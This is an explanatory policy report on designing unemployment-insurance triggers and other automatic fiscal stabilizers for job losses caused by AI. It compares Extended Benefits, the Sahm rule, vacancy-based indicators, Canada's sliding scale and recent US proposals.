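# Designing automatic fiscal stabilizers tied to job displacement by AI

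## What automatic stabilizers do and what a link to AI would add

An automatic fiscal stabilizer is a tax or spending programme that cushions a fall in incomes under existing rules, without new legislation. A worker who loses her job owes less income tax and may qualify for unemployment benefits or food assistance. When she finds work again, her tax bill rises and the benefits stop. In a recession, millions of people lose income at once, and the lower taxes and added benefits keep household spending from falling as far as it otherwise would. A stabilizer tied to artificial intelligence (AI) would respond more narrowly, expanding benefits under a rule written in advance when measured job losses from AI passed a certain level.

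### Automatic and discretionary policy

The alternative to automatic stabilizers is discretionary fiscal policy, in which a legislature votes for a tax cut or a spending increase after a downturn has begun. Its weakness is timing. Brookings' *What are automatic stabilizers?*, an explainer written before the 2020 recession, gives the dates for the 2008 downturn. The first stimulus act became law quickly, in February 2008, about two months after the recession began, but the largest package came five quarters after the start. By then, spending on automatic stabilizers had reached 2 percent of potential GDP, the most that the economy can sustainably produce. Discretionary support ended abruptly in 2013, when unemployment was still high, while automatic support continued. Sheiner and Ng, whom Brookings cites, estimate that automatic stabilizers supplied about half of all fiscal stabilization from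 1980 to 2018.

Congress acted much faster in the pandemic, but its support was no steadier. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2026), Congress started a $600 weekly supplement to unemployment benefits at the end of March 2020, let it lapse in late July and brought it back at $300 in late December, with a six-week stopgap by executive action in between. No rule tied those dates to labour market conditions.

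Still, legislators who wait can see what kind of problem they face and fit the help to it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, acknowledges this advantage in *Economic Downturns* (2025). The advantage is probably greater with AI than with an ordinary recession, because legislators writing a rule today have to guess what form the job losses will take.

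Most automatic stabilizers work without anyone measuring the economy. When incomes fall, tax receipts fall too, and benefit spending rises because more people qualify under existing rules. Taxes account for about three-quarters of the total effect on the federal budget. A few stabilizers instead depend on a trigger, a measured condition that changes the rules by switching a benefit expansion on or off. The standing American example is Extended Benefits (EB), a 1970 programme that adds weeks of unemployment benefits in states where unemployment is high. Economists have also proposed triggers based on the Sahm rule, which signals a recession when the three-month average unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its low of the previous 12 months.

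A laid-off worker's tax bill falls without anyone having to measure layoffs. A stabilizer with a trigger can work only as well as the statistic it relies on, and GAO warns that judging economic conditions in real time is hard even in ordinary downturns. Based on interviews with 21 experts and a literature review, GAO concluded that good stabilizers are timely, temporary, targeted and predictable. An AI-linked trigger would have to meet the same standards while relying on a statistic that is harder to measure.

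### How unemployment insurance works

Unemployment insurance (UI) is the obvious programme to expand, but any expansion would start with the gaps UI already has. UI, a joint federal-state programme created in 1935, temporarily replaces part of the wages of workers who lose jobs through no fault of their own. Federal law sets the outline and each state fills in the details, so there are 53 separate programmes, including those of the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands.

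A claimant must have earned enough in a job the programme covers over a 12-month base period before the job loss. She must have lost the job through no fault of her own, which generally rules out people who quit. She must also be able to work, available for work and looking for it. Self-employed people, including many contractors and gig workers, generally cannot claim.

Most state unemployment insurance formulas replace half of a claimant's previous weekly wage, up to a maximum that varies widely by state. *UI Benefits Have Not Kept Up With the Rise in Unemployment* (2026), from NELP, an advocacy group for workers, puts the maximum at $235 a week in Mississippi and $1,152 in Washington state. The national average payment was about $492 a week in the year to July 2026, according to the Department of Labor. Most states pay benefits for up to 26 weeks, though Florida and Arkansas stop at 12.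 In the year to July 2026, 36 percent of recipients used up their benefits.

Employers pay for nearly all of this. A federal tax of 0.6 percent on the first $7,000 of each worker's annual earnings, at most $42 per worker, covers administration, loans to states that run short, and half the cost of EB. State payroll taxes fund the regular benefits. Under a system called experience rating, an employer's state tax rate rises with the amount of UI its former workers have drawn, up to a ceiling. A company that lays off staff after adopting AI can therefore expect a higher tax bill, but simply stopping hiring does not trigger an increase.

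Nationally, 28 percent of the unemployed received UI in 2025, with a range from 8 percent in Florida to 52 percent in Minnesota, according to Chiarenza's *Why don't more out-of-work people receive unemployment insurance?*, written for the Federal Reserve's community development network. Those who qualify get about 40 percent of their former earnings on average.

Cramer and Nunn (2026) explain in *Understanding Eligibility and Take-Up in State Unemployment Insurance Programs* that the 28 percent figure divides the number of people claiming UI by the number of unemployed people in a household survey, many of whom were never meant to qualify. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), 7.1 million people were unemployed in October 2026. Of these, 3.2 million had lost a job or finished a temporary one, 0.8 million had quit, 2.3 million were returning to the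 labour force after time away, and 0.8 million were looking for their first job.

Falling eligibility explains only part of the decline in the share of unemployed people who receive benefits. Cramer and Nunn estimate that the eligible share fell by 5.4 percentage points between 2000 and 2024, while the share receiving benefits fell by more than 9. They attribute some of the decline in eligibility to states cutting the maximum number of weeks of benefits and to a growing proportion of long unemployment spells. Some people who qualify never apply, because they expect to find work soon, find the process too much trouble or do not know how to file.

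UI can therefore miss a rise in unemployment. NELP points out that the number of unemployed people grew by nearly 700,000 between January 2025 and February 2026, while the number on state benefits stayed at about 1.85 million. NELP blames restrictive state rules, and Florida's figures are consistent with that explanation. Its unemployment rate rose from 3.4 to 4.3 percent over 2025, while its number of recipients fell by almost 13 percent. But the gap could also arise when unemployment rises because firms stop hiring, since many of the newly unemployed then cannot claim benefits even in generous states.

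### Cyclical, structural and ordinary unemployment

Every economy has some unemployment from ordinary turnover. Even when total employment barely changes, as Cramer and Nunn point out, large numbers of people are leaving one job and starting another, and many spend some weeks without work in between. Cyclical unemployment comes from too little demand. Customers spend less, firms cut staff, and the same or similar jobs return when spending recovers. Structural unemployment arises when jobs disappear permanently and the people who held them do not match the remaining vacancies, usually because they have the wrong skills or live in the wrong place.

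Official accounting attributes only cyclical changes in the budget to automatic stabilizers. The Congressional Budget Office's *Effects of Automatic Stabilizers on the Federal Budget* starts with a "noncyclical" rate of unemployment, which covers normal turnover, skill mismatches and all other causes except changes in total demand. The budget office then estimates how much federal spending changes as actual unemployment departs from that rate, and how much tax revenue changes as GDP departs from its potential. When both gaps are zero, the measured effect of the stabilizers is also zero. If AI raised the noncyclical rate itself, UI spending would rise, but this method would not count the increase as automatic stabilization.

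The accounting reflects a difference in what the money can do. In a recession, benefits support the spending that brings jobs back, and the government can stop paying extra once the economy recovers. If the jobs have gone for good, benefits still protect a household's income and give a worker time to search or retrain, but more spending won't restore the old job, and there may be no recovery to show when the extra payments should end. If the rest of the economy is already running at capacity, a large expansion of benefits could also raise prices, a risk GAO identifies for stabilizers generally.

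*Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, from the Washington research organization Equitable Growth, argues that unemployment insurance (UI) was built for cyclical shocks and that even a reformed version would fall short if AI restructured the labour market. That seems right about UI as a complete answer. It is less damaging to the case for a stabilizer, because a structural shock that nobody cushions may turn into a cyclical one. When displaced workers cut their spending, other people can lose their jobs too.

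### How displacement can appear

AI displacement is the loss of an existing job, or of one that would otherwise have been offered, because AI does the work. It can happen without a layoff. In an invented example, an insurance company has 100 claims clerks, each earning $1,000 a week, and adopts new software that lets 70 clerks do the work of 100.

The company might dismiss 30 clerks next month. They would appear in the statistics as job losers, and most could claim UI. Or the company might lay no one off but stop replacing clerks who leave. If 20 leave each year, the staff is down to 70 after eighteen months. The loss then falls on the 30 people who would have been hired. No employer laid them off, and those just out of college often lack the earnings record that UI requires. In a third case, a dismissed clerk finds work within two weeks at a call centre that pays $700. She counts as employed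 and her UI stops, although she earns 30 percent less than before.

The company has cut the same 30 positions in every version, but regular UI works tolerably well only for the clerks who are laid off and stay out of work. Whether it works as well for them as for other claimants is unknown. The California Policy Lab is studying whether workers in occupations exposed to AI enrol in UI at the same rate as others and draw it for as long, but results from the study, *AI and the Future of Work*, are not yet available.

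A link to AI could make stabilizers respond to job losses that are serious for the people affected but small in the national totals. If AI displaced 500,000 of the roughly 171 million people in the US labour force and all of them stayed unemployed, the national unemployment rate would rise by about 0.3 percentage points, too little on its own to trigger the Sahm rule. A trigger that measured AI displacement directly might respond to such a loss, and the benefits tied to it might reach people whom regular UI leaves out, such as the graduates whom the insurance company never hired. But it would add a problem of attribution, because someone would have to establish how much of an observed job loss AI caused. Falling tax receipts and EB don't require this.

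The US unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, the latest month available. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes the drop of a tenth of a point to people leaving the labour force, which shrank by about 178,000 that month. People who stop looking for work are not counted as unemployed, so a low rate is weaker evidence of a healthy job market than it seems. Even so, the rate had stayed between 4.1 and 4.3 percent from March to October, and broad job loss from AI has not appeared in the aggregate data. Concern about such job loss has still produced so many proposals that Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) offers policymakers a framework of "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts".

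### The decisions a designer faces

With the record of existing triggers as a guide, a designer has to settle the following matters, roughly in this order:

1. Whether the trigger needs to know the cause. An AI-specific trigger fires only on job losses that someone has attributed to AI, while a cause-blind trigger responds to labour market conditions whatever caused them.
2. How to measure displacement, either by counting the layoffs that employers themselves ascribe to AI or by estimating AI's share from labour statistics.
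3. Whether individual workers must also obtain certification, an official finding that they lost their jobs for a cause that qualifies them for aid.
4. How large the losses must be before benefits expand, which places or occupations the expansion covers, and what switches it off.
5. Which payments expand, by how much and for how long, and who pays for them.
6. How to keep the trigger working when employers, states or claimants have reason to distort the figures, or when the data fail to arrive.

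## How existing triggers work and how well they have performed

Extended Benefits is the closest existing model for a stabilizer tied to AI. In this century's recessions, it has mostly started late or not at all, and Congress has had to pass temporary extensions of unemployment benefits.

### How Extended Benefits switches on

After claimants use up their regular unemployment insurance (UI), Extended Benefits (EB) pays them the same weekly amount for a further period. Whether a state offers EB depends on one of two measures of unemployment. The insured unemployment rate (IUR) is the share of workers covered by UI who are currently claiming it, which state agencies calculate from their own records. The total unemployment rate (TUR) is the share of the labour force without work and looking for it, estimated from a household survey. Unlike the IUR, the TUR includes graduates looking for a first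 job, people who quit, and people whose benefits have run out.

The Congressional Research Service gives these thresholds:

| Trigger | Level required | Look-back test | Added weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IUR, mandatory for every state | 5% over 13 weeks | At least 120% of the average for the same 13 weeks in the two previous years | Up to 13 |
| IUR, optional | 6% | None | Up to 13 |
| TUR, optional | 6.5% | At least 110% of the rate in the same period of either of the two previous years | Up to 13 |
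| TUR, optional, higher tier | 8% | Same as above | Up to 20 |

A state can adopt both optional triggers, one or neither, but a state that meets more than one trigger does not get the combined weeks of benefits. The look-back test requires unemployment to be high relative to its recent past as well as above a threshold. Without this test, a state whose unemployment never fell below the threshold would pay EB permanently.

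The 1970 law generally limits EB to half of a person's regular entitlement, so someone in Florida with 12 weeks of regular benefits could receive only six more, rather than the full 13. Claimants also need at least 20 weeks of full-time covered work in their base period, or the equivalent. They lose EB if they refuse "suitable" work, which here means any job within their capabilities, so a laid-off programmer could have to take one that pays far less than her old job.

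These invented figures show how a state that has adopted the TUR option switches on and off. Its TUR was 4.5 percent in year 1 and 4.8 percent in year 2.

| Year | TUR | IUR | 110% of TUR one year earlier | 110% of TUR two years earlier | EB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.6% | 2.4% | 5.3% | 5.0% | 13 weeks |
| 4 | 8.2% | 3.9% | 7.3% | 5.3% | 20 weeks |
| 5 | 8.2% | 3.6% | 9.0% | 7.3% | 20 weeks |
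| 6 | 8.2% | 3.3% | 9.0% | 9.0% | Off |

In year 3 the TUR of 6.6 percent exceeds the 6.5 percent threshold and is well above 110 percent of both earlier rates, so EB switches on. In year 4 the TUR passes 8 percent and the maximum rises to 20 weeks. In year 5 unemployment has stopped rising, and the state passes the look-back test only because its rate is still at least 110 percent of the year 3 rate. By year 6 the state fails both comparisons, and EB switches off even though unemployment is as high as it has been at any point, which is a problem if job losses are lasting.

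When a state triggers off, all Extended Benefits (EB) payments stop at once, regardless of how many weeks individual claimants have left. A claimant in the fifth of her 20 weeks loses the remaining 15.

If this state had not adopted the TUR option, it would have paid no EB in any year, because its IUR never reached 5 percent. The Department of Labor (2026) put the national IUR at 1.2 percent in late June 2026, when the unemployment rate was a little above 4 percent. If the two rates kept that ratio, total unemployment would have to pass 17 percent before the IUR reached 5 percent. In a deep recession, the IUR would be higher relative to total unemployment, because more of the unemployed would have been laid off and could claim UI. But in a state where few unemployed people receive UI, the mandatory trigger may stay off even through a severe downturn.

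Cost is one reason states haven't adopted the TUR option, since their payroll taxes have to cover half of EB payments. If 30,000 people in the invented state each drew $400 a week for 12 weeks, payments would total $144 million and the state's share would be $72 million. From March 2020 to September 2021 the federal government paid nearly the whole cost, and 13 states adopted TUR triggers that were to expire when the full federal funding did. Those states were evidently willing to use a more sensitive trigger when the federal government paid for it.

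No state is known to be on Extended Benefits (EB) now. As of July 2026, none had paid EB for any week of unemployment since April 9, 2022. But workers are still running out of regular benefits. In Oregon, thousands do so every month, according to The Daily Chronicle's *More Oregonians are using up their jobless benefits* (November 2026).

### EB's record in three recessions

The 2001 recession began in April, but the Extended Benefits (EB) programme was active in only a handful of states. Congress created a temporary programme of extra weeks of unemployment benefits in March 2002, four months after the recession had ended.

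The next recession began in January 2008. Congress again passed its own extension that June, when EB was on in very few places. EB became a large programme only after February 2009, when Congress temporarily took over the full cost and many states adopted the TUR trigger. The look-back test then became the obstacle, much as in year 6 of the example. Congress let states also compare current unemployment with the rate three years earlier, but EB still shut off across the country during 2012, while national unemployment was around 8 percent.

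In 2020 the mandatory trigger did better, because mass layoffs raised UI claims almost everywhere and a 13-week average responds quickly to a shock of that size. In a hypothetical state where the IUR jumps overnight from 1.2 to 12 percent, the average reaches 4.5 percent after four weeks and 5.4 percent after five, enough to trigger EB. The five-week delay matters mostly to people whose benefits were already running out when the recession began, because someone laid off in the first week can draw up to 26 weeks of regular benefits before needing EB.

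The Hamilton Project, an economic policy programme at Brookings, concludes that Extended Benefits (EB) has provided little timely stimulus. Congress extended benefits nationally five times in about four decades. NELP's *The Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act Will Help Workers* attributes this to triggers that are too unresponsive and to the weakness of the regular unemployment insurance system.

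The triggers are only part of the explanation, at least for 2020. Congress's temporary pandemic programmes paid out about $661 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. Only $85.3 billion of that went to extra weeks for people who had exhausted their benefits, while weekly supplements cost $443.6 billion and benefits for the self-employed and others outside regular UI cost $131.8 billion. About 87 percent of the money therefore paid for things EB cannot provide, however well its trigger works, because EB only adds weeks for people who already qualified for regular UI.

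### The Sahm rule

Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, designed her rule in 2019 to start direct payments to households early in a recession, without waiting for Congress or an official announcement. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) committee that dates American recessions has taken 6.3 months on average to announce that one has begun, and took 11 months in 2008.

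Let u(t) be the national unemployment rate in month t. The three-month average is

ū(t) = [u(t) + u(t−1) + u(t−2)] / 3

and the Sahm indicator is

S(t) = ū(t) − min{ū(t−1), ū(t−2), …, ū(t−12)}.

The rule signals a recession when S(t) is at least 0.5 percentage points. Averaging removes some of the month-to-month noise in the survey. Subtracting the recent low gives the rule a look-back test but no level test, so it responds to a rise in unemployment from any starting level. Sahm defended that choice in an Australian interview quoted in Econbrowser's *Sahm Rule* (2026), saying that countries enter recessions when unemployment is high and "when it's relatively low as well". Because the rule has no level test, unemployment could rise by 0.4 points a year indefinitely without triggering it.

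The Sahm rule also uses data that hardly change after publication. Sahm notes in *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* that the Bureau of Labor Statistics revises the unemployment rate only once a year, for seasonal factors. GDP figures, by contrast, can change substantially long after a policymaker has acted on them. But the rule needs an unbroken series, and in 2025 the Bureau had no unemployment rate for October, so it had to compare November's with September's.

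In *Has the Recession Started?* (2024), Michaillat and Saez tested the rule on the nine recessions from 1960 to 2022, alongside their own rule, which also uses job vacancies. The table gives the number of months from each recession's official start to the start date each rule produced. A negative number means the rule's date came first.

| Official start | Sahm rule | Rule with vacancies |
|---|---|---|
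| May 1960 | 4 | 2 |
| January 1970 | 1 | 0 |
| December 1973 | 6 | 2 |
| February 1980 | 0 | −1 |
| August 1981 | 3 | 2 |
| August 1990 | 2 | 0 |
| April 2001 | 2 | −1 |
| January 2008 | 1 | 3 |
| March 2020 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2.1 | 0.8 |

The Sahm rule signalled all nine recessions with no false alarms. It would have signalled about nine months before Congress extended unemployment benefits in 2002 and about four months before it did so in 2008.

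This record makes the rule look somewhat better than it is. The dates come from revised data, and Michaillat and Saez assign a crossing to the previous month if that month's reading was closer to the threshold. In real time, a user must also wait until the following month for the figures. More importantly, 0.5 is the lowest threshold that produces no false alarms over these same years, so the absence of false alarms partly results from the choice of threshold.

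No single threshold for the rule works once earlier decades are included. The indicator reached 0.6 points in 1959 without a recession. A slightly higher threshold would have avoided that false alarm, but in 1934 the indicator reached 4 points, also without a recession. A threshold above 4 would miss many later recessions, including that of 1990, when the indicator peaked at 1.5.

A threshold of 0.5 points also does not suit every country. The OECD's *Can we predict recessions using only unemployment data* (2026) describes a test in 32 countries that estimated a separate threshold for each. Even with these separate thresholds, the rule missed some recessions, and its performance varied considerably between countries. Australia's central bank prefers a threshold of 0.75 points, which a surprise jump in the country's unemployment in late 2026 did not reach. American states also differ from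 one another, so a national threshold applied state by state would need its own testing.

### The 2024 false alarm

The Sahm rule signalled a recession with the July 2024 data, but no recession followed. The indicator stood at 0.53 percentage points when calculated from the published unemployment rate, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics rounds to one decimal place. With unrounded figures, it was 0.49, just below the 0.5 threshold, and did not cross it until August, when it reached 0.54. If payments to every household had depended on the rule, rounding would have determined which month they went out.

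The Sahm rule reading fell to 0.43 points by October 2024 and 0.27 by February 2025, according to the *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* (2025) in FRED, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database. The NBER never declared a recession.

Days before the July figures came out, Fortune (2024) reported Sahm's view that immigration and the after-effects of the pandemic were "magnifying the increase in the unemployment rate". Immigrants looking for their first job in the country count as unemployed, so a large influx can raise the rate without a wave of layoffs. She concluded that a recession was not imminent, though the risk had grown.

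The cost of a false alarm depends on which policy the trigger activates. Unemployment did rise in 2024, and extra weeks of UI would have gone only to people who were out of work and had exhausted their regular benefits. Direct payments, the policy Sahm had in mind in 2019, would have wasted far more money because they would have gone to millions of households whose incomes had not fallen.

The rule is far below its threshold. EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no signals as of Dec. 3* (2026) gives a reading of 0.00. The jobs report published the next day lowered the three-month average further, because unemployment fell to 4.03 percent before rounding, the lowest rate since January 2025 (Berger, *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, 2026). Unemployment would have to rise by about half a point, and stay there long enough to move the average, for the rule to signal a recession. In a labour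 force of 171 million, that means roughly 850,000 more people out of work.

Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November even as the unemployment rate fell. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Welcome to the new zero*, reports economists' estimates that almost no new jobs may be needed each month to keep unemployment steady, because the labour force is barely growing. Berger considers the November figures ordinary noise in a recovering job market and criticizes coverage that dismissed the fall in unemployment. On either view, employment can now stagnate without setting off a trigger based on the unemployment rate.

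### Adding job vacancies

Michaillat and Saez tried to make the Sahm rule both faster and more reliable by adding a second series. When a recession begins, unemployment rises and employers advertise fewer jobs. Their vacancy indicator mirrors Sahm's. If v̄(t) is the three-month average of job openings as a share of the labour force, then

V(t) = max{v̄(t), v̄(t−1), …, v̄(t−12)} − v̄(t),

which is the fall in vacancies from their recent high. The combined indicator is the smaller of the two:

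M(t) = min{S(t), V(t)}.

For this purpose they include the current month when finding the low point of unemployment, so that S(t) cannot be negative.

Because the rule uses the smaller value, both series have to deteriorate before it triggers. This makes the rule slower for a given threshold. But random bumps in the two series tend to come at different times, so the minimum is less noisy and the threshold can be lower. In June 2003 the unemployment indicator reached 0.5 without a recession, so Sahm's version can't use a lower threshold. The combined indicator reached only 0.28 that year, so Michaillat and Saez could set their threshold at 0.3.

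Michaillat and Saez also added an upper threshold of 0.8 points, the highest that would still have detected every recession since 1960. Between the lower threshold of 0.3 and the upper one, the rule gives a probability of recession instead of a yes or no. In August 2024 the indicator was 0.54, so the probability was (0.54 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3), or 48 percent. A benefit formula could use this scale, for instance by paying half of a supplement when the probability is 50 percent, though they caution that their indicator has no direct link to the right fiscal policy.

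Going back to 1929, the new rule identified all 15 recessions without a false alarm, but only with a reduced upper threshold. A later version of the paper gives average delays of 1.2 months for the new rule and 2.7 for Sahm's. The new rule then failed on its first new case, when the indicator crossed its lower threshold in the spring of 2024, months before the Sahm rule did. In March 2025 Michaillat told KAZU (2025), a public radio station in California, that a recession had been under way since April 2024. In mid-2025, Econbrowser's *Michaillat-Saez Recession Indicator* (2025) found that the indicator had fallen substantially but was still above the lower threshold.

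Michaillat has since accepted that there was no recession in 2023–24. His paper *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (2025, updated October 2026) treats the period as a labour market slowdown that many rules wrongly flagged as a recession. He built 95,832 indicators by smoothing and combining unemployment and vacancies in different ways, and kept the 1,028 that identified all 15 recessions from 1929 to 2025 with no false alarms. None of the 4,356 indicators that used unemployment alone met this standard.

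As 2024 showed, a perfect fit to the past is weak evidence that an indicator will keep working, so Michaillat also tested ways to choose among the indicators with perfect records. He cut off the data at several dates, selected indicators using only the earlier data, and scored them on the next episode. The worst method was to choose the indicators that had given the earliest first warnings. The single earliest one accumulated 23 "probability-months" during the 2023–24 slowdown, equivalent to declaring a recession certain for almost two years when there was none. The best method was to choose the indicator that had soonest reached certainty of a recession.

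Michaillat then simulated the procedure from 1978 onward, using only the data before each episode to choose the indicators. In the six recessions since then, it gave a first warning 1.2 months after the start on average but took 4.8 months to reach certainty, only slightly faster than the NBER's 6.3 months. It also falsely signaled a recession during the 2023–24 slowdown. The current version gives a recession probability of 0 percent for August 2026.

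The 2024 error may be more instructive for designing an AI stabilizer than the successes. Unemployment drifted up and vacancies fell without a recession, and the figures could look much the same if AI led firms to stop hiring. Recession researchers count the 2024 signal as a mistake, but a designer who wanted to help people shut out of jobs might want a trigger that responded to that pattern. If AI instead left displaced workers unable to fill a growing number of vacancies, unemployment and vacancies would rise together, and the combined rule would not trigger.

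### What better triggers would cost

In 2019, Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese proposed repairing EB while keeping its basic structure. According to the Hamilton Project's summary, their plan would widen eligibility for regular UI and do more to get eligible people to claim it. The federal government would pay the full cost of EB, removing states' financial reason to refuse a sensitive trigger. The plan would also drop the look-back tests. Two new permanent tiers would raise the maximum duration of benefits, including regular weeks, to 60 weeks when a state's unemployment rate crossed 9 percent and to 73 weeks at 10 percent. The current maximum is 46 weeks in a state with 26 weeks of regular benefits. Whenever EB was on in a state, everyone receiving UI there would also get an extra $50 a week, about a tenth of the current average payment.

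The $50 supplement would reach every recipient from the first week that EB was on, whereas extra weeks help only people who have been unemployed for months, so little of that money arrives early. Dropping the look-back tests is harder to judge. In the invented state above, it would keep 20 weeks available in year 6 and for as long as unemployment stayed at 8 percent. That would be right if jobs were still scarce, but it would also make a temporary expansion open-ended. The *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Senate Democrats introduced in October 2026, would also provide full federal funding and change the triggers.

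In a later paper, Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber examined whether automatic extensions would cost more than improvised ones. *Economists weigh a new approach to unemployment insurance* (Dizikes, 2022) describes their method. They used Bureau of Labor Statistics data to simulate each state's labour market from 1996 to 2019, then calculated what different rules would have paid. Some rules used a Sahm trigger, while others used tiers based on the unemployment rate, adding 13 weeks of benefits at 5.5 percent, 26 at 6.5 percent, 39 at 7.5 percent and 52 at 8.5 percent. They also varied how long the extensions lasted after unemployment fell back below the threshold.

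The tiers are much more generous than Extended Benefits (EB). The hypothetical state would have offered 26 extra weeks of benefits in year 3 instead of 13, and 39 in year 4 instead of 20. Yet total spending in the simulations was very close to what Congress approved after the 2001 and 2007–09 recessions, because Congress ended up paying for long extensions anyway. The automatic versions would have spared claimants the uncertainty of waiting for a vote, which sometimes came after their benefits had expired.

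The simulations also showed a tradeoff between speed and accuracy. Gruber explains that with a lower threshold, people might get benefits a month earlier, but the government would sometimes extend them in a state whose unemployment soon fell again.

Gruber blames budget accounting for the lack of such triggers in law. The Congressional Budget Office must measure a proposal's cost against existing law, which includes no future emergency extensions. An automatic extension therefore looks like entirely new spending, even if Congress would almost certainly have voted for a similar one anyway.

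His argument is persuasive for ordinary recessions, though, as the paper notes, Congress may not act in future as it has in the past. The argument doesn't carry over easily to AI. Congress has usually extended benefits in recessions, which gave the simulations a baseline, but it has no such habit for job losses that occur while national unemployment is low. A trigger that responded to those losses would probably add to spending, and its supporters would have to defend the increase.

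### Canada's sliding scale

Canada's Employment Insurance largely avoids the problem of choosing a single threshold. The government divides the country into about 60 regions and updates each region's unemployment rate every month, generally as a three-month average. That rate determines how many hours of work a claimant needs to qualify and how many weeks of benefits she can receive.

Where regional unemployment is 6 percent or less, a claimant needs 700 hours of insured work in the past year. The requirement falls by 35 hours for each further percentage point, down to 420 hours where unemployment is above 13 percent. Benefits also last longer where unemployment is higher, up to a maximum of 45 weeks. A worker with 700 hours gets 14 weeks in a region at or below 6 percent and 22 weeks in one between 9 and 10 percent. A worker with 1,820 hours, a full year of 35-hour weeks, gets 36 weeks in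 the first region and 44 in the second.

The adjustment moves in steps of one percentage point of unemployment, but each step is small. A region that goes from 7.9 to 8.1 percent adds about two weeks of benefits. In an American state, the same rise can extend EB from 13 weeks to 20, and a drop to just below 6.5 percent can end EB altogether. Errors in the unemployment statistics therefore do less damage in Canada. The regional rate at the start of a claim also fixes its length, so a later improvement in the local economy does not cut off people already receiving benefits.

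The Canadian scale also helps people whom EB cannot, because its entry requirements fall as unemployment rises. A young worker with 500 hours of work gets nothing in a region with 6 percent unemployment but qualifies in one with 12 percent.

Canada's scale has no look-back test, so regions with chronically high unemployment have easier access and longer benefits year after year. Critics say this props up seasonal work and treats workers with identical records differently according to where they live. The scale also responds only after local unemployment has risen. In April 2025, facing American tariffs, the Canadian government acted before such a rise by temporarily adding one percentage point to the unemployment rate used for most regions and treating no region's rate as lower than 7.1 percent. This let workers in every region qualify with 630 hours or fewer.

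## Deciding whether the trigger needs to know the cause

Extended Benefits (EB), the Sahm rule and Canada's sliding scale all respond to unemployment regardless of its cause. A stabilizer for AI job losses could use a similar cause-blind trigger, or an AI-specific one that starts benefits only when someone has shown that AI is taking the jobs. A cause-blind trigger can use existing statistics, while an AI-specific one needs a new estimate of AI's effect on jobs, which people will contest as soon as money depends on it.

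The cause of job loss can matter to the trigger, which determines when benefits expand, or to the eligibility rules, which determine who gets them. A law could lengthen benefits for every unemployed worker once AI displacement passed some level, without asking why any of them lost their jobs. It could also expand benefits when unemployment was high and reserve an extra payment for workers displaced by AI. Some common objections to AI-specific aid are objections to narrow eligibility, so a trigger based on AI displacement can avoid them if eligibility stays broad.

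### What the current proposals measure

The most fully worked-out cause-blind design is in the U.S. Senate's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025), a bill from Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon and six colleagues. It would give a state 13 extra weeks of benefits whenever any one of these conditions held:

- The state's total unemployment rate (TUR) averaged at least 5.5 percent over three months.
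- The national TUR averaged at least 5.5 percent over three months, in which case every state would qualify.
- National unemployment had risen enough to meet a test that is essentially the Sahm rule.
- The state's insured unemployment rate was at least 5 percent, with no look-back test.

The maximum would rise through the same tiers that Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber simulated, up to 52 weeks at 8.5 percent. The federal government would pay the whole cost. After a state triggered off, claimants could keep drawing their remaining weeks for up to six months.

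None of these conditions depends on why people are unemployed, and the bill's sponsors were thinking of recessions. The *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Sen. Bennet, 2025) describes the bill as fixing weaknesses that the pandemic exposed, and does not mention AI.

In October 2026 Wyden released a draft successor, the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, this time in response to AI. "Americans feel the looming fear of AI job losses," he says in the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). The draft would again lengthen benefits in downturns. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports a maximum of 52 weeks when the unemployment rate reaches 8.5 percent. Because the trigger is the unemployment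 rate, benefits would lengthen whether AI or a banking crisis caused the job losses.

AI does matter in the draft's new Transition Wages section, which would support displaced workers while they retrain. The Senate Finance Committee describes the recipients as workers displaced by "AI disruption". Blake describes them as people displaced by technological change, which would also include a warehouse worker replaced by a conventional robot.

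Accounts also differ on how long the support would last. Blake gives up to 26 additional weeks, but also cites a Roll Call report of income support lasting up to two years. The two figures would agree if a worker could draw 26 weeks of regular benefits, then 52 extended weeks, then 26 weeks of Transition Wages, for a total of 104 weeks. But CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) describes the change as doubling benefits to 52 weeks, which would make the total shorter.

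*AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026) relays a March report that Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii planned a different response and would unveil two bills in the following months. The plan included an excise tax on AI companies' revenue and federal support for hiring by state and local governments. These measures would reportedly start once unemployment had been at 5.5 percent for two quarters.

The AI company Anthropic (2026) sorts its recommendations for US policy into three tiers. It uses the unemployment rate as the main trigger because it is a widely understood, regularly measured and direct gauge of the labour market's health. When unemployment is about 5 percent and workers are changing jobs unusually fast, Anthropic recommends wage insurance, training grants and investment accounts that give every American a stake in growth. At about 10 percent, it would add longer unemployment insurance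 (UI) and monthly payments to people who have exhausted UI or cannot find a first job. If unemployment exceeded its historical peaks, the government would have to replace income for a large share of the workforce over a long period.

These tiers are closer to scenarios than to rules an agency could apply. "Historical peaks" could mean the 14.8 percent of April 2020, the highest rate in the official monthly series, or the roughly 25 percent that economists estimate for 1933. The first two tiers are also far apart. Moving from 5 to 10 percent unemployment would put about 8.5 million more people out of work, and the 2025 bill would have reached its top tier before Anthropic's second tier began. Anthropic also wants governments to watch wages, labour force participation, underemployment and labour's share of national income, but it sets no thresholds for them.

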